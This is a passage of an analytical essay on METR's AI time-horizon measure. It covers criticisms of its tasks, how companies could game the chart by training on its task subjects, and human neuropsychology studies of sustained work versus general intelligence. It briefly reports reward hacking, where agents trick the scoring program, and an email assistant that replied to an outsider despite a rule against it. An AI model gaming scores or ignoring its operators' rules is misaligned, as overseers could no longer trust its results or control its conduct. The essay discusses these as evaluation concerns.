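Witkin argues that many of METR's tasks are so contrived that its chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He credits METR with listing the differences between its tasks and real work itself. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote that automatic marking leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. None of their tasks involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes.

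Software test tasks differ from real work in ways that mostly make them easier. For example, an agent might have to move a company's customer records to a new database. In a test, it can try the move, see an error and start again. In a company, the first attempt might overwrite an address that a colleague changed that morning, and the agent would need to find out who changed it. A system could do very well on the test without having learned to avoid irreversible mistakes.

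In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI made the related criticism that most AI benchmarks, including METR's, use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. It said this was a deeper problem than a shortage of hard tasks. A suite with many more such tasks would measure strong models more precisely, but it would not reveal more about how they perform on work where nobody has defined success.

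METR largely agrees with these criticisms on its results page. It says that its tasks are "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor", that most jobs involve other people and results no algorithm can score, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. It therefore disagrees with Witkin mainly about whether such a limited measure is still worth having. The trend is useful for tracking how quickly AI is improving at well-specified software work, and Kwa and colleagues found similar improvement on the messy tasks in their suite, but neither fact justifies reading the chart as a forecast for every office job.

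METR responded more practically in its November update by adding open-ended tasks and tasks that only people can score. These tasks make the evaluation more realistic but harder to interpret, because human judges disagree and marking takes time.

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR misses real progress by not testing Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for programming. It attributes much of the improvement in practice between April and December 2025 to these harnesses rather than to better models. METR's results page, however, lists both among the harnesses it chooses from after trying a model on a small set of tasks, though the criticism may have been fair for some earlier measurements. If harnesses matter this much, a longer horizon might partly reflect software built for programmers, which would help with programming more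 than with other work.

### Training for the test

A company could also lengthen its models' horizons by training them on the kinds of task METR uses, without making them more capable in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. METR had published the subjects of these tasks, so a company could focus its training on them, for example by using security contests.

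With only 14 tasks in that range, passing one more would raise the success rate there by about seven percentage points. If the whole curve shifted by that much, a model's 50% time horizon would grow by about 40%. The actual effect would be smaller because the fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, but passing three or four more tasks could still look like real progress on the chart.

Customers want agents that can find security holes, and a company that trains its models for this would get a longer horizon as a side effect, without cheating. The models' new security skills would be real but might not help with bookkeeping. Claude models have longer horizons than their index scores predict, which is what we would expect if Anthropic had concentrated on the kinds of work in METR's suite, although it could have other causes.

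METR has dealt with part of this problem. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger suite, so each task has less influence on the result. Most of the longer tasks are private, and METR runs them only through providers that don't keep the data. It also looks for reward hacking, where an agent tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task, and several people review each suspicious run.

These measures make it hard for a company to train on METR's tasks, but they can't stop it from training on the same subjects. METR could look for the effect of such training by recalculating each model's horizon with one subject left out at a time, much as it removed the public tasks from Claude Opus 4.6's results. If a model's horizon fell sharply without the security tasks, that would suggest its strength was mostly in security. If the horizon stayed the same, that would still be evidence only about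 the remaining subjects, most of which are also software.

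## Can sustained work and general ability come apart?

If training a model on a few subjects can increase the length of tasks it can complete, sustained work and general ability must be partly separate in AI systems. Psychologists have measured both in people, and brain injuries sometimes damage one much more than the other.

### Intelligent people who couldn't run errands

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tested three patients whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception. In one open-ended test, each patient had 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks. They could switch tasks at any time but had to follow a few rules about order and timing. In another, they had to complete a list of errands on a shopping street, also under a set of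 rules. All three had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients couldn't bring back an earlier intention unless something in front of them prompted it. A person who stops at the baker's on the way to post a letter needs to do this without a prompt, because nothing in the shop is a reminder of the letter. The engineer building the data pipeline also needed this ability, to connect a wrong total with a sentence read six hours before.

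Such patients are a known puzzle in neurology, which Burgess, Alderman and colleagues call "Mesulam's mystery". Some people with frontal-lobe damage pass the usual tests in a doctor's office but are badly handicapped in daily life. In the best-known case, a man still had superior measured intelligence after an operation on his frontal lobes, but could no longer meet his personal and professional responsibilities. The changes were still there eight years later, and he tested so well that people took him for a malingerer.

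In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Daniel Tranel and colleagues repeated the errands test in a real shopping mall with nine patients who had damage low on the inner surface of both frontal lobes. These patients didn't differ from other brain-damaged patients in IQ or on standard tests of planning and mental flexibility, but in the mall they made more errors than both healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. They did not do significantly worse than the other groups on the six-task test in the laboratory, so the difficulty depended on how much structure the setting gave them.

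### Had the patients really kept their general ability?

A high IQ score can hide a large loss of ability after frontal lobe damage. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill already learned, such as vocabulary, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The Wechsler scale, the IQ test doctors use most, relies heavily on crystallised intelligence. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) found that frontal patients with superior Wechsler scores scored 20 to 60 points lower on fluid intelligence. A patient with a Wechsler IQ of 130 could therefore have a fluid intelligence score anywhere from 70 to 110.

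John Duncan proposed that keeping hold of a goal is close to the core of general intelligence. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) studied what they called goal neglect, in which people disregard a requirement they understood and still remember. *Binet's Error*, a later paper on intelligence and development, describes the test. Participants see pairs of letters and digits in quick succession. They have to read out only the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and change sides when a particular cue appears. People may fail to change sides even when they can recite the rule.

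Goal neglect was extremely common after frontal-lobe damage, but some healthy people showed it too. It was closely linked to general intelligence when the task was new, gave little feedback about errors and imposed several requirements at once. Long projects often have these features. AI agents also fail in a similar way, as when the email assistant answered an outsider while the rule against it was still in its text. If Duncan and colleagues are right, a system that stays on course through long, unfamiliar work has something close to general ability, as the shared-capacity version of the argument requires. However, their test is short and people can neglect a goal within minutes, so a long task may only give more opportunities for neglect.

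### What later studies found

Later work supports Duncan for some tests and Shallice and Burgess for others. In the card-sorting test that doctors commonly use, the patient has to work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Roca, Parr and colleagues found that loss of fluid intelligence entirely explained why patients with frontal lobe damage did poorly on this test. In *"Executive functions" cannot be distinguished from general intelligence*, Royall and Palmer (2014) tested 193 older people without dementia and found nothing in their executive functions (planning and self-control) that was separate from memory and general intelligence.

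Multitasking tests give a different result. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, which summarises studies by Roca's team, reports that loss of fluid intelligence did not explain poor multitasking in several groups of patients. The team later found the same in patients with bipolar disorder.

The most detailed study is *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (2022), by Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, including Duncan. They compared 30 healthy people with 32 patients whose lesions varied widely in location. In the Hotel task, participants imagined trying out for a job at a hotel and had nine minutes for three sorting jobs. None of the jobs could be finished in that time, so the aim was to spend three minutes on each. The score was the total deviation from this plan in seconds, which averaged 335 for patients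 and 158 for healthy people. Extra time on one job left less for the others, so half the score is the time spent on the wrong job, or nearly three of the nine minutes for patients and a little over one for healthy people.

The patients also had lower fluid intelligence, with an average IQ of 96 against 107, but this didn't account for the difference in the Hotel task, their poorer results on a test of decisions in everyday situations, or their slowness in switching after a long spell on one task. Fluid intelligence did correlate with the Hotel score, with a magnitude of 0.34, so differences in one go with about 12% of the variation in the other.

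Smith and colleagues also found that patients who did badly on one of the lifelike tests didn't reliably do badly on the others. Only one of the ten correlations among the patients' scores was statistically significant. The six patients who scored worst relative to their intelligence had damage in quite different parts of the brain. Smith and colleagues concluded that lifelike tasks combine many abilities, and that damage to any of them can spoil the result, rather than depending on one special ability to manage complex behaviour.

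This is close to the sampling version of the argument from task length, in which long tasks are hard because they need many skills at once. It counts against a single capacity for keeping work coherent, at least in people. But in a group of 32, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest shared ability.

Results from people without brain damage also suggest a weak link. Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Distinct aspects of frontal lobe structure mediate age-related differences in fluid intelligence*, gave a fluid intelligence test and a ten-minute version of the Hotel task to more than 500 adults. The correlation between the two was 0.38. Both abilities decline with age, fluid intelligence much more steeply (a correlation with age of −0.67, against −0.29 for multitasking), and this inflates the figure. Removing the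 effect of age leaves a correlation of about 0.26:

(0.38 − 0.67 × 0.29) / √((1 − 0.67²)(1 − 0.29²)) ≈ 0.26

Among people of the same age, how well someone divides ten minutes among five jobs only weakly predicts how well they solve new problems. The true link is probably stronger, because a ten-minute test is a noisy measure. Adam Scholl makes a similar point informally in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. He compares forecasting powerful AI from METR's tasks to predicting skill at discovering new mathematics from skill at grocery shopping, and says that knowing several mathematicians taught him how uncorrelated such skills can be.

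None of these tests lasted longer than a shopping trip. They show that an intelligent person can be bad at organising half an hour of tasks, but they provide little evidence about projects that take months.

### Jaques and the length of a job's longest task

Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst who studied organisations, had a theory about those longer projects. From the late 1940s he worked with the Glacier Metal Company, a London engineering firm, where he looked for a way to compare the responsibility of very different jobs. He chose to measure it by "time-span of discretion", the longest period for which an employee has to use their own judgment before the manager can tell whether that judgment was good enough.

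To measure a job's time-span, Jaques asked the manager rather than the employee how long it would be until each piece of work was due, or until slightly substandard work would come to light. The longest of these periods was the job's time-span. If a manager reads a typist's letters every afternoon and the typist has no assignments that take longer, the time-span is a day. If a sales manager has eighteen months to open up a new region, the time-span is eighteen months, even if most of the work in any week is answering customers.

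Jaques found what he took to be natural breaks in these figures, and sorted jobs into levels:

| Level | Longest task | Typical job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day to 3 months | Machine operator, clerk |
| 2 | 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Head of a department |
| 4 | 2 to 5 years | General manager |
| 5 | 5 to 10 years | Head of a business unit |
| 6 | 10 to 20 years | Executive over several businesses |
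| 7 | 20 to 50 years | Head of a very large corporation |

Jaques also claimed that people have a matching limit on the length of the tasks they can handle, and that this limit grows along a predictable path through adult life. He called it the person's "time-horizon", decades before METR used the term. He thought the limit grows because the person becomes capable of more complex thinking, and that task length is a sign of this complexity. A person at the first level can follow a procedure and deal with obstacles one at a time, while a person at the fourth has to run several projects at once and trade them off against one another.

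His main evidence was that people in jobs with the same time-span gave similar answers when he asked them in confidence what their job ought to pay, whatever their occupation or actual pay. In a study at Honeywell, the American engineering company, published in 1971, Roy Richardson found a strong correlation between time-span and the pay that employees thought fair. Other tests in the 1960s and 1970s gave the theory less support.

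Even the favourable results are mostly about jobs. They show that people see long assignments as more responsible, but not that a person's mind has a maximum task length. Senior people get longer assignments, more pay and more respect, and many of them are also more able, so these things would rise together even if length measured nothing about thinking. The manager also sets the time-span, so an incompetent person can be given a five-year project and keep it until somebody notices.

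Time-span also doesn't follow difficulty very closely. A surgeon may finish an operation in four hours and know by the next morning whether it worked, while a forester waits thirty years for the trees to mature. Jaques could reply that he counted knowledge and skill separately from the capacity for complex thinking. That defends his theory, but it also means that a long time-span was never meant to show how many kinds of work a person could do.

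METR's measure avoids some of these problems. It counts hours of work rather than calendar time, so it would exclude the waiting that fills most of a forester's thirty years, and it records whether the system succeeded rather than what somebody trusted it with. But Jaques had an advantage that METR lacks, because he was studying people, who can all talk, shop, read a colleague's mood and learn a new job. A manager who hears that somebody ran a factory well for five years can assume this breadth, and may not notice how much a judgment of that person's general ability depends on it.

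### Machines with one and not the other

Software can work at one task for a long time and have almost no breadth. A thermostat can control the temperature for twenty years. OpenAI Five, which was trained to play the video game Dota 2, is a better example because its early choices affect what it can do later. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of it. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, while a typical chess game has around 80 moves. It had to give up small gains for an advantage half an hour later while a human team worked against it, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions.

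After ten months of training, OpenAI Five could play only Dota, and with only 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters. A game takes a person 45 minutes, so the system's time horizon would also be short if anyone calculated one. By contrast, the system that solved Towers of Hanoi without an error made 1,048,575 moves, which would take a person about 291 hours, or seven working weeks, at one second a move. That is a very long task in human time, but the system has only one skill and doesn't need to look ahead.

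The chatbots of 2023 could handle many kinds of tasks, but not long ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, could explain a legal clause, suggest causes for a rash, translate a poem and find a mistake in a short program. Morris and colleagues classed that year's ChatGPT as general. Yet METR later measured horizons of only a few minutes on software tasks for models of GPT-4's generation.

People tried almost immediately to get these models to do longer tasks. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, gave GPT-4 a goal and let it choose its own next steps. It became known for getting stuck in loops, much like the GPT-4 runs in Kwa and colleagues' tally that kept repeating failed actions.

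GPT-4 is weaker evidence that sustained work and general ability can be separated than it looks, since its abilities in most of those fields were also shallow. Better evidence would be a system that was expert in every field but still couldn't sustain work. None has existed, but a commenter in a forum discussion about coherence described a hypothetical one. If developers kept improving a system's answers to every kind of problem that people already know how to solve, but never improved its ability to break a new problem into a combination of solved ones, it could become better than most people at most tasks and still have a very short time horizon.

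The commenter added that this system could not solve new problems, including those whose solution follows from things it already knows. If the system can solve 1,000 kinds of problem, there are a billion ways to put three of them in a row. Most of these chains are useless, but if even one in a million is useful, the system would miss 1,000 useful chains, as many as the kinds of problem it can solve. The commenter concluded that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because AI companies want the kind of intelligence that can build such chains.

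Another participant replied that this mixes up two meanings of coherence. One is the ability to put many things together, and the other is how well the parts of a system work together compared with how well they could. Google can do far more than it could with ten employees, but it is probably less well coordinated. A student who memorises a textbook's theorems becomes better at mathematics, although the new knowledge fits less well with everything else the student knows. A system can therefore become more capable and less coordinated at once, as long as its abilities grow faster than the waste from poor coordination. If that happens in AI systems, their time horizons could rise even while they work wastefully and inconsistently.

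### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

Whether general ability requires sustained work depends on which tasks count. Richard Ngo's one-second AGI doesn't need to sustain work, but his one-month AGI has to be able to found a startup, which requires keeping many decisions consistent for weeks. General ability at long tasks therefore requires sustained work by definition.

If a month's work is only a long series of short tasks, a system that is good at every short task could do it, provided something else chose the tasks and passed on the results. Auto-GPT was an attempt at this, and choosing the tasks turned out to be the hard part. Choosing the next task well, given everything that has happened so far, is itself a task that has to be done within minutes, and the 2023 models did it badly. If a better harness now does some of the choosing, the ability belongs to the model and the harness together.

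OpenAI Five and the Hanoi system show that sustained work isn't sufficient for general ability, but they are extreme cases, since nobody would call either of them general. The models that people argue about know something about nearly every field, so a defender of the argument can claim only that sustained work is sufficient when combined with broad knowledge. The human evidence makes even this doubtful. The patients whom Smith and colleagues tested could do badly on one lifelike test without doing badly on the others, which suggests that being able to sustain one kind of work doesn't guarantee being able to sustain another. AI systems may differ from people in this respect, but some models have unusually long horizons for their score on Epoch's index, which suggests that they aren't entirely different.

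Sustained work implies general ability if the long tasks come from many fields. A system that finishes month-long projects in law, nursing, engineering and forty other occupations is general on any reasonable definition. Much of the evidence for its generality comes from the variety of its tasks, but variety alone wouldn't be enough, because GPT-4 could do useful work in many fields but only a few minutes of it in each.

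If a system can do long tasks in ten randomly chosen fields, that is fairly good evidence that it can do them in at least three-quarters of all fields. Success in thirty would be good evidence for nine-tenths. This is because a system that can do long tasks in a share s of all fields has a chance of sⁿ of succeeding in all n fields picked at random. A system that can work in only three-quarters of fields would pass a test of ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10), and one that can work in 90% of them would pass a test of thirty about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

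Testers choose fields where they can time skilled people and have a program mark the result, rather than choosing at random. Developers also find it easiest to train models in these fields, so ten of them may be little better evidence of general ability than two or three. For example, a system could have a perfect record in software, mathematics, data analysis and network security and still fail at all work whose quality only a person can judge.
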